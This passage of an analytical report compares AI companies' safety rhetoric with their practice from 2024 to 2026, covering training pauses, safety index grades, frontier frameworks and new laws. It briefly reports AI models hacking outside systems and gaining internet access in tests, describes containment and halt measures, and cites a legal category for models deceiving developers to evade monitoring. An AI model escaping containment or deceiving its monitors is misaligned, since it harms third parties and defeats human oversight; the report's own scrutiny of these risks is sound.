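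Altman and Brockman preferred an agreement between companies. As TNW reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. (In the administration's new terminology, this means they would rather never build AI.)

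Limits like these need a way to measure ability. Pachocki's suggestion was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then for N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

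A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity would be 5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is attractive because developers can compute one number for any model, provided they agree on the text and on how to divide it into tokens.

Anthropic responded within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so the limit might not slow the most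 worrying kind of progress. This is a serious objection to using perplexity as the measure, but it doesn't rule out limits based on other measures.

### Two pauses, a delay and a wait

Both companies had by then actually slowed some of their work, so there is something to compare with the warnings.

| Measure | Length | Reason given | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 18 August | two weeks | stronger safeguards, after a model reached outside systems in a test | other training |
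| OpenAI, from 20 September | 11 days | a research model had gained limited internet access | product launches |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | at least six weeks | better security and alignment | smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic, for each new frontier model | 14 days | an experiment | uses other than capabilities research |

OpenAI stopped its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it tightened the permissions and network access of its research systems, eWeek reported. The September pause was broader, covering both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It began three days before the Security Council meeting, so OpenAI had already acted when Altman spoke there.

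The second pause also produced lasting changes. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also introduced safety cases and a review at each step from research to staff use to public release. An 11-day pause does little to change when dangerous models arrive, but these measures directly address what went wrong in the summer.

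OpenAI's record that autumn was otherwise mixed. On 29 September, while training was still paused, it launched a personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Halfway through Altman's keynote, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary of the emails behind that story, executives had called for faster testing. In early October three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work".

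Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei announced that it would not start before January and said that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, had each followed a failure. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Its scaling policy did not clearly require either step, because since February the policy had committed Anthropic to a delay only in two competitive situations.

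The training delay probably has a tiny effect on the overall pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six-week training delay. The model behind this estimate relies on many uncertain assumptions, but a small effect is plausible because rivals keep training and the company continues its own smaller experiments. The estimate also supports the employees' claim that one developer acting alone can't do much about the frontier.

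If Anthropic spends the six weeks on better security and alignment, its next model may still be safer than it would have been, which the forecasters' number does not measure. The 14-day wait is easier to criticise. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, but his own company chose less than a quarter of that. He could answer that a company can't accept a delay alone that it could accept if everyone had to wait. The 14 days at least give Anthropic some practice at following a rule it wants for everyone.

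### Who gains from the warnings

In September, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from warning people about their own products. The experts, analysts and former government evaluators it interviewed thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, according to ABC News. The AP pointed to the November midterm elections and to the money the companies and their investors stood to make from selling shares. On this account, the companies saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market just when they needed capital.

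An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. This is broadly true, although the regulation it sought was milder in 2025 than in 2026. OpenAI couldn't say the same after Altman's 2025 testimony. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, instead cited the training pause and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". That was a better answer than another statement of concern would have been, but it was also an argument for self-regulation, which is roughly what the critics suspected OpenAI of wanting.

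The election can explain only part of the timing. The employees wrote in July, after the first hacks, and Amodei had published his long essay in January. Both companies' leaders were still pressing for limits at the end of November, after the election, though by then they had a new Congress to persuade. The share sales are mixed evidence of a financial motive. Some investors may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful" and pay more for the shares. But Altman said that OpenAI would delay its sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay weakens the financial explanation, although OpenAI was reportedly raising at least $30 billion privately at the same time.

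Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that "once again we're talking about existential risk" while dangers that already exist get less attention. Her example was military AI, which people already use to kill. The accord supports her point, since none of its four layers covers military use, and several signatories sell AI to the Pentagon. It gives less support to the AP's suggestion that talk of unproven threats distracts from hacking by AI agents, because those hacks prompted the new round of warnings and are the only loss-of-control problem the accord names.

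Sacks attributed the calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". When Amodei published the November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", the same charge he had made against Anthropic a year earlier. The charge is strongest against rules with high fixed costs, such as resident evaluators, which a company worth trillions can afford and a newcomer can't. It is weakest against the waiting period, which makes a developer wait before using its best model to build the next one. That rule hurts whichever company is ahead, and in late 2026 that was often Anthropic. OpenAI's plan seems more open to the charge, because the established companies would negotiate the limits among themselves, but Sacks's best-known remark was about Anthropic's plan.

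*Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 per cent of Americans surveyed lacked trust in AI executives and only 34 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives. An executive who warns of catastrophe may therefore persuade people that AI is dangerous but not that the executive should manage it.

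## Whether safety practice changed with the wording

In December 2024, a few weeks before the change of administration, seven outside experts graded six AI companies from A to F for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The institute has repeated the grading three times. The grades rose during 2025, when the companies wrote least about safety, and on average stopped rising in the first half of 2026, when catastrophic-risk language was returning. Taken at face value, the grades show practice moving in the opposite direction from the wording. They are too rough to prove this, but they allow several companies to be compared on similar questions.

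### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F nothing.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
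| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Zhipu AI, later Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

For each edition, the institute's staff collect company documents, benchmark results, press reports and survey responses. The reviewers then grade each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer grades every area. The overall score is the average of the six area grades.

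Four people have sat on every panel: the computer scientists David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. A panel picked by R Street would presumably have given higher grades. But the choice of panel affects how high the grades are more than whether they rose or fell, since the core of the panel stayed the same.

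The number of indicators and reviewers changed between editions. The first edition had 42 indicators. The second, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), had 33 indicators and six reviewers; the third, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), had 35 and eight; and the latest, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), has 37 and seven. The five companies at the top of the table averaged 1.28, 1.76, 1.87 and 1.78 across the four editions. Most of the rise came between the first two editions, when the list of indicators changed most. The small fall in 2026 is due to xAI, without which the average would have risen from 2.04 to 2.07.

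The scores are noisy. DeepSeek's nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, and its safety practices are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C when its score fell by only 0.03.

The survey distorts the scores too. Five companies answered it for the December 2025 edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Five answered again in 2026, but xAI was no longer one of them, and its score fell by almost half. Some of that fall reflects missing information, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. (Some of it probably reflects conduct. The reviewers also objected to the mass production of sexual images with xAI's Grok, including images of minors.)

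The index is also partly circular as a measure of whether practice followed words, because one of its indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A chief executive who starts talking about extinction can therefore raise the company's grade even if its safety testing stays the same.

#### What the area grades add

The risk assessment grades best reflect what companies did, because the institute tells reviewers to judge assessments that companies have carried out and to ignore promises. Anthropic got a C+ in 2024, followed by C+, B and C+. OpenAI got a C, followed by C, B and C+, and Google DeepMind got a C, followed by C-, C+ and C+. So these three companies' testing ended up about as good as before the wording changed, or slightly better. The grades were highest in late 2025, while the wording was still muted.

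The grades for safety frameworks are less reliable. Anthropic received a B-, its highest grade yet in that area, five months after giving up most of its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be right, since the rest of Anthropic's policy had become more detailed, but an average grade can therefore rise even when a company drops its most important commitment.

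The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The erosion doesn't closely match the changes in wording, since it began while companies were avoiding the word "safety" and continued after several had returned to it.

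Single practices are easier to follow than grades:

- In July 2025 Anthropic was the only company to have run human trials on biological risk, controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm. A year later the reviewers found no such trials for any of the flagship models they looked at. Anthropic may have tested others, since the index covered Claude Opus 4.7 and not the stronger Mythos.
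- Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy by July 2025. By 2026 Anthropic had published one as well.
- Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses, as the Future of Life Institute describes them. (Google's old ban covered weapons and not all military work.)

Practice changed with the wording most clearly in military work. The companies wrote more about national security and also sought more defence contracts. But "security" here means national advantage, and we can't tell from this whether the companies tested their models more or less thoroughly for biological weapons risks.

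### Two narrower tests of safeguards

Some raters test the models by attacking them instead of reading documents. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to make them reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break.

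The results for OpenAI and Google show the limits of predicting a company's safeguards from its documents. OpenAI loosened its written rules in 2025, yet a year later its safeguards against misuse were still among the two best of the four. Google had meanwhile added more and more about misalignment to its framework, but attackers could get past its safeguards for the price of a cheap phone.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a second rating in December. The rating combines four public tests with a new one to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including when users try common tricks, while still answering harmless ones. FAR.AI calls its ranking a security leaderboard and Artificial Analysis calls its own a safety index, but both test much the same property, and neither would detect a model that deceives its developers.

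### How many companies have frameworks, and whether they bind

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Seoul commitments had grown from 16 signatories to 20 by then, so 12 of 20 had kept the promise to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of the other eight: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It doesn't account for the remaining two. Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026.

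It is easier to verify that a company has published its framework than that it has implemented it. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still working on theirs.

The frameworks cover weapons much more consistently than loss of control. METR's list of the dangers in each framework includes biological or chemical weapons for 11 of the 12, all but Cohere's. It includes misalignment or loss of control for only three, those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. Several others have a category for autonomous replication or for models that automate AI research, which overlaps with loss of control. Cohere left out autonomy on purpose, arguing that studies of the danger were too immature. One would expect companies that think in terms of security to cover weapons more consistently, but the change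 in wording can't have created all of the gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI had ordered their dangers in a similar way before 2025.

The frameworks' titles are no guide to their content. Only four of the 12 titles contain the word "safety", and neither of the two frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored highest, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, has "safety" or "security" in its title.

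Stelling and colleagues, who work with the non-profit SaferAI, scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34 per cent, OpenAI 33, G42 of the United Arab Emirates 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median across all 12 was 18. They disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

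METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. However, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies leave themselves discretion over serious steps such as a pause, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that several measure their risk against what competitors do. Seven of the 12 companies gave internal auditors no role. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for carrying out the policy.

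The study scores documents rather than conduct, so a company with careful staff but a thin document scores badly. Anthropic's score is for its document before the February 2026 rewrite. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

xAI shows how little a framework can constrain. A draft of its policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, and in August it published a final version without them.

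### System cards from 2024 to 2026

System cards became somewhat more complete. Wang and colleagues found that at the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk in the White House commitments. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited three of seven companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with reporting substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism, and judged that their cards had improved marginally. By mid-2026 Meta was running more of its own tests and using more outside testers, though it had left out manipulation. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including no data on whether its model could automate AI research.

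These raters used different standards, so their counts aren't strictly comparable over time. Still, the reviewers saw a slight improvement in the 2025 cards, which should have shown some decline if companies had stopped testing when they stopped saying "safety".

One reviewer complained in 2025 that model cards usually didn't explain how a particular test related to a particular danger or state the test's limits. A reader could learn a model's score on a set of biology questions but have no idea whether it was alarming. The 2026 panel complained that almost no company had a truly independent review of its tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of "broad internal use" of the model by its own staff.

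None of these ratings measures how promptly the cards appear, so the only evidence on timing comes from individual cases. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, and xAI released Grok 4 without one. Although xAI did worse, Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 per cent for disclosure, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, because it had promised to share its results. Google, whose framework makes no commitment to publish system cards, received 25 per cent.

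### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this compulsory. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, so a three-week delay like Google's would now probably be illegal.

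Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

1. a theft of, or other unauthorised access to, a model's weights that causes death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
3. a loss of control that causes death or injury
4. a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

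The fourth kind of incident is close to the hypothetical case of a model that resists correction. Companies that leave misalignment out of their letters to Washington must still report it to California when it fits this definition. The definition is narrower than it looks. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitoring.

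California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives the companies' words legal force, but also gives companies a reason to choose vaguer ones. A firm can break a rule that says "we will pause" but can hardly break one that says "we may consider pausing." Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Even the maximum fine is less than a short delay would cost the richest developers.

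New York's RAISE Act uses the same four events but allows only 72 hours for an ordinary report, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, but the law now requires it to notify one. The reviewers also noted that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it became law.

#### The European code

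The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has a chapter titled "Safety and Security". Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must describe how they intend the model to behave, including how it should rank conflicting principles and what it should refuse. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

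| Company | EU code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | signed | signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | signed | signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | signed | signed, framework published |
| xAI | signed the "Safety and Security" chapter only | signed, framework published |
| Meta | declined | signed, framework published |
| Mistral | signed | signed, no framework |
| Z.ai | no public position | signed, no framework |
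| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | no public position | not signed |

Signatures predict very little about a company's safety practice. Mistral signed both texts and came last in the index. xAI accepted only the code's safety chapter and then received a failing grade. Meta refused the code and improved more in 2026 than any other company. It must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to find another way to show that it does.

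#### Testing in the name of national security

The American government has also intervened without a new statute. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July.

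This intervention is stricter than anything under Biden, and nobody involved needed to use the word "safety". It is the best evidence that changing the vocabulary need not weaken the practice. It also shows the limit of framing the issue as security. The government's stated concern was cyber capabilities, so a model with hidden aims but mediocre hacking ability would not have given officials that reason to intervene.

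*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before each release, which Hashim and colleagues consider a formal version of what the administration already does. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, although OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked for such an override in 2025.

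### Practices that outsiders cannot see

All the evidence above depends on what companies disclose or what outsiders can test in a finished product. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are true, and it doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely publish anything about it. This seriously limits any comparison of words and practice, because nobody outside the companies can tell whether those that talked more about security in 2025 also spent more on it.

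Outsiders also can't see how long testers had with most models, how much computing power went to safety research, or how staff used a model before release. They usually don't learn about models that a company decided not to build, and they can't see what government testers found now that CAISI has stopped publishing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reported in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, but it did not say which firms had shared what.

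A lack of known whistleblowers is especially hard to interpret. The reviewers disagreed about it because it could mean that a company's workplace is healthy or that its employees are afraid to speak up. The White House accord's auditors could see some of this, but the accord doesn't require them to publish their findings.

### Words and practice, company by company

In the table below, "together" means that words and conduct changed in the same direction at about the same time, not that one caused the other. Musk has spoken often about AI risk, but xAI has published too little about policy for anyone to trace a change in its wording. The index reviewers found a similar gap at Google between Demis Hassabis's public concern and the conduct of the company, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy".

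| Company | Main change in wording | Main change in practice | Did they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost dropped "safety" in Washington in 2025; warned of extreme risks in 2026 | looser release rules and reportedly shorter tests in 2025; two training pauses in 2026 | together |
| Anthropic | argued from national security in 2025; wrote of existential threats in 2026 | stricter safeguards in May 2025; gave up most of its promise to pause in February 2026, then held back a model and delayed training | apart until early 2026, together since |
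| Google | replaced its weapons pledge with support for national security; wrote more about misalignment | took on classified military work; weakened its commitment to halt development | together on military work, apart on misalignment |
| Meta | argued for open models and American leadership in 2025; added loss of control in 2026 | more testing in 2026, and a new model with closed weights | together in 2026, cannot be matched before |
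| xAI | few company statements apart from Musk's own | removed thresholds from its framework; released Grok 4 without a model card | cannot be matched |

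## Four explanations for the change, tested against the cases

A single cause is unlikely to explain why words and conduct changed together at OpenAI but diverged for a while at Anthropic. There are at least four possible explanations.

Political accommodation means companies changed their language and their policy requests to please the new administration. Commercial pressure means they wanted to raise money, win customers and keep up with rivals. Translation means they kept making the same requests in words that sceptical officials would accept. The fourth explanation is that the risk itself changed. Models became more useful to hackers and to people trying to make biological weapons, so companies had more reason to write about security.

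| Explanation | When the wording should change | Where it should change most | What should happen to the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political accommodation | soon after January 2025 | texts for Washington | requests move towards what the administration wants |
| Commercial pressure | around restructurings, fundraising and share sales | wherever money or regulation is at stake | costly promises get weaker |
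| Translation | whenever the reader changes | texts for sceptical officials | requests stay the same |
| Real change in risk | as models reach dangerous abilities | everywhere, including technical documents | more about cyber and biological threats |

The explanations overlap. A company that translates its requests into new language is also accommodating its reader, so distinguishing translation from accommodation requires checking whether the requests changed along with the words.

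### Changes before and after January 2025

Political accommodation fits both the timing of the changes and the difference between audiences. Within eight weeks of Trump's inauguration, Google dropped its weapons pledge, Anthropic took down the White House commitments and OpenAI sent its submission to Washington. OpenAI's web articles, which it writes for a general audience, changed much less than its letters to officials.

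Other changes came too early for the election to have caused them. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024 and published its approach to national security before the election. Meta was already presenting open models as a source of American leadership while Biden was president.

Pérez-Urbina offers more systematic evidence of an early start. The study measures how strongly AI leaders express what it calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. From an initial list of 19 executives and investors, Pérez-Urbina kept the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The study uses two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025.

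Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences for or against the doctrine, counted the labels per 1,000 words, and gave double weight to the most central beliefs and the most forceful replies to critics. Two scores follow from the totals:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

Suppose a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress, each with a weight of 2, and four that overvalue efficiency, each with a weight of 1. Per 1,000 words, they contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If dismissive replies to critics add 2 more points and the opposing sentences come to 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 ÷ (10 + 5), or about 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means an even split.

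Adherence rose between the first and second text for five of the seven authors, and four of those five also became less balanced. The most extreme texts in both directions date from late 2023 onwards, after ChatGPT launched, so Pérez-Urbina describes the leaders as polarised. Andreessen's manifesto was at one end and Amodei's remarks on Anthropic's scaling policy were at the other. Only Suleyman became less enthusiastic after the launch.

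Four of the five authors whose scores rose (Altman, Amodei, Andreessen and Khosla) published their second texts before the November 2024 election, so only Pichai's rise could reflect the new administration. In 2020 he wanted regulation to consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability", but by February 2025 he wanted policy that dealt with risks "without stymying innovation".

Pérez-Urbina suggests several causes, including technical breakthroughs, commercial excitement, competition with China and a backlash against calls for caution. Those calls were prominent in early 2023, when 18 of the 19 leaders did not sign an open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models. Many of these leaders later began to openly dismiss or play down such concerns.

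The evidence for a turning point at ChatGPT's launch is weaker than it looks, though. Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before it and one from after. Ten of the 14 texts come from after the launch, so most of the extreme scores would probably fall there anyway. For example, four of the five texts that most often dismissed concerns are from that period, but five texts picked at random would typically include three or four from it (5 × 10 ÷ 14 ≈ 3.6). Amodei's two texts are also about different subjects, a safety policy and the benefits of AI, so his higher score may not mean he changed his mind.

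Pérez-Urbina also left out speeches, interviews and social media posts, so Musk and Hassabis are missing. The scores measure enthusiasm for technology, not a preference for "security" over "safety". The study supports only the conclusion that several leaders were already writing more enthusiastically about AI before Trump won.

#### Money and rivals

Commercial pressure explains the timing of some changes that politics doesn't explain. OpenAI removed "safely" from its tax return a month after restructuring. The Financial Times' sources attributed OpenAI's shorter tests to American rivals, and Anthropic said it withdrew its promise to pause because of competition.

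Commercial pressure is hard to test as an explanation because these companies are nearly always raising money, so it fits almost anything they say. Some critics said that OpenAI went quiet about safety for the sake of profit, and others later said that it warned of catastrophe for the same reason. It is easier to test the narrower claim that promises that require time or money get weaker over the years, whoever is in government.

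Zhu (2026) found roughly that pattern in *Silent Revision*, which traced 710 commitments across successive versions of companies' safety frameworks. Of the changes, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the results. Zhu also counted any change that went in both directions as a weakening, which raises the figure. Even so, three-quarters is a lot for documents that companies usually present as improving with experience. The result fits steady pressure on burdensome promises better than a single political shock.

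### What the companies told Europe

If companies were adapting their language to Washington, they should have sounded different elsewhere. One test came in July 2025, when they had to decide whether to sign the EU's code of practice.

OpenAI used different language with the White House than it did when writing about Europe. Its March submission to the White House used the word "freedom" 22 times, by Tech Brew's count (2025), and "safety" three times in 15 pages. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, a much shorter text, uses "safety" eight times and never uses "freedom". It cites the Bletchley and Seoul summits as proof of the company's record, and mentions neither China nor national security.

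OpenAI also changed what it said about European rules to suit its audience. In March, it complained to Washington that state laws, some of them "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI", could burden American companies and undermine national security. In July, it told Europeans that transparency, accountability and safety had always been at the forefront of its work, and that the code reflected the same principles. A company can accept a code about documentation and still oppose broader laws, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, though few readers of one would have expected the other.

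Part of the difference comes from the subject. The code has a chapter on safety and security, so a company announcing that it will sign will naturally mention both. But Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* never uses the word "safety". In it, Google predicts that AI could add 8 per cent a year to Europe's economy by 2034, and worries that the rules could slow development and expose trade secrets. xAI criticised the rules more bluntly. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it said one part of them promoted AI safety but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

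OpenAI also used innovation language in Europe, and most of it came before its discussion of safety. It complained that regulation had taken "the limelight" and said it was time to "flip the script". So Washington's preferences can explain why OpenAI talked about China and freedom in March, but not why OpenAI and Google wanted lighter rules on both continents, which commercial interest explains more simply.

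Anthropic provides the closest comparison, because it addressed both audiences within days. On 21 July it said that it would sign the European code, which it thought matched its values of "transparency, safety, and accountability", in the words of CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The White House published its AI Action Plan two days later. Anthropic responded by asking for transparency standards in the US too, but presented them as a step towards "securing American AI leadership". This is an almost pure case of translation, because Anthropic wanted openness from developers in both places and gave each government a reason it would like.

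### Did the requests stay the same?

The translation explanation fits Anthropic less well over a longer period. In October 2024, before the election, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called for narrow regulation and urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". Less than five months later, Anthropic asked the White House to build up its testing capacity and supported compulsory tests only conditionally. Both texts treat AI as dangerous and call for government involvement, but Anthropic asked for less in the second.

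By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for more again. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes obligations on frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, disclose incidents and answer to the government. If Anthropic had only been translating in 2025, its request should have stayed about as strong throughout. It seems to have lowered the request for an unfriendly reader, which is accommodation, though of a limited kind. (It could reply that a request for regulation would have gone straight into the bin.)

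Translation does not explain OpenAI's change, because its policies changed as well as its vocabulary. Altman suggested licences in 2023; in 2025 the company wanted voluntary cooperation and protection from state laws. In its March submission, OpenAI still wanted developers to follow technical standards that "help keep AI safe for everyone", but it wanted the government to have much less power to enforce them.

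People outside the companies also recast safety proposals in security language. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (March 2025) proposed that developers write a "national security case", which closely resembles a safety case, before they release a frontier model. The proposal still included enforcement, since a government agency could order changes to companies' safety and security measures after an incident. The think tank IFP asked the White House for research into "AI reliability and security" and for more capacity to evaluate American and foreign models.

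The March 2025 submissions already contained evidence that the risk had really changed. Anthropic reported on its own model's biological abilities and also told the White House that DeepSeek's R1 had answered "most biological weaponization questions" in early tests, in a passage quoted by Platformer. OpenAI warned that DeepSeek's models more readily gave instructions for identity fraud and other crimes. These findings were reasonable to report, but they were also convenient, because each company could criticise a Chinese competitor while raising a danger.

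A real change in risk therefore helps explain why the companies wrote about biological and cyber threats. It doesn't explain why they stopped using the word "safety", which had covered the same threats in 2023, or why OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework after its models had reached the old limit.

### Warnings the president did not want

Political accommodation explains the events of 2026 least well. Amodei and Altman took their warnings to the United Nations in the same month that Trump was calling the risks a "HOAX", and in November Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits on development. If the companies had gone quiet to please the administration, they should have stayed quiet during this period.

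Anthropic also gave its warnings to less friendly readers. In June, Amodei wrote mainly for the US federal government, the same audience as in March 2025, and this time explicitly named "loss of control risk". He argued that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and opposed any federal override of state laws unless Congress passed an adequate federal law.

The explanation can still hold if companies were responding to what the administration did rather than what the president posted. In the same month, Trump asked developers for early access to their models and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend one. Officials had become more open to talking about danger. Other politicians mattered too, with a midterm election coming in November. But this version of accommodation is hard to test, because almost any statement would please some politician. It also doesn't explain Amodei's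 January essay, which came months before any of these events.

Changed risk fits the cases much better. Warnings grew in 2026 as models found serious software flaws, broke into other organisations' systems and perhaps reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability. This explanation predicts warnings about cyber and biological threats. The companies also talked about loss of control and self-improvement, but the summer's break-ins were evidence of that kind of danger. The wording also became more uniform across audiences. At the end of July, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described the company's practices to Europeans, putting safety and security side by side. Within three weeks, OpenAI was warning the general public about its own models' cyber abilities.

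Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so the timing doesn't fully distinguish a change in risk from commercial pressure. But a company that only wanted to impress investors could have issued the warnings without delaying training.

### Ethics-washing, with and without the word "safety"

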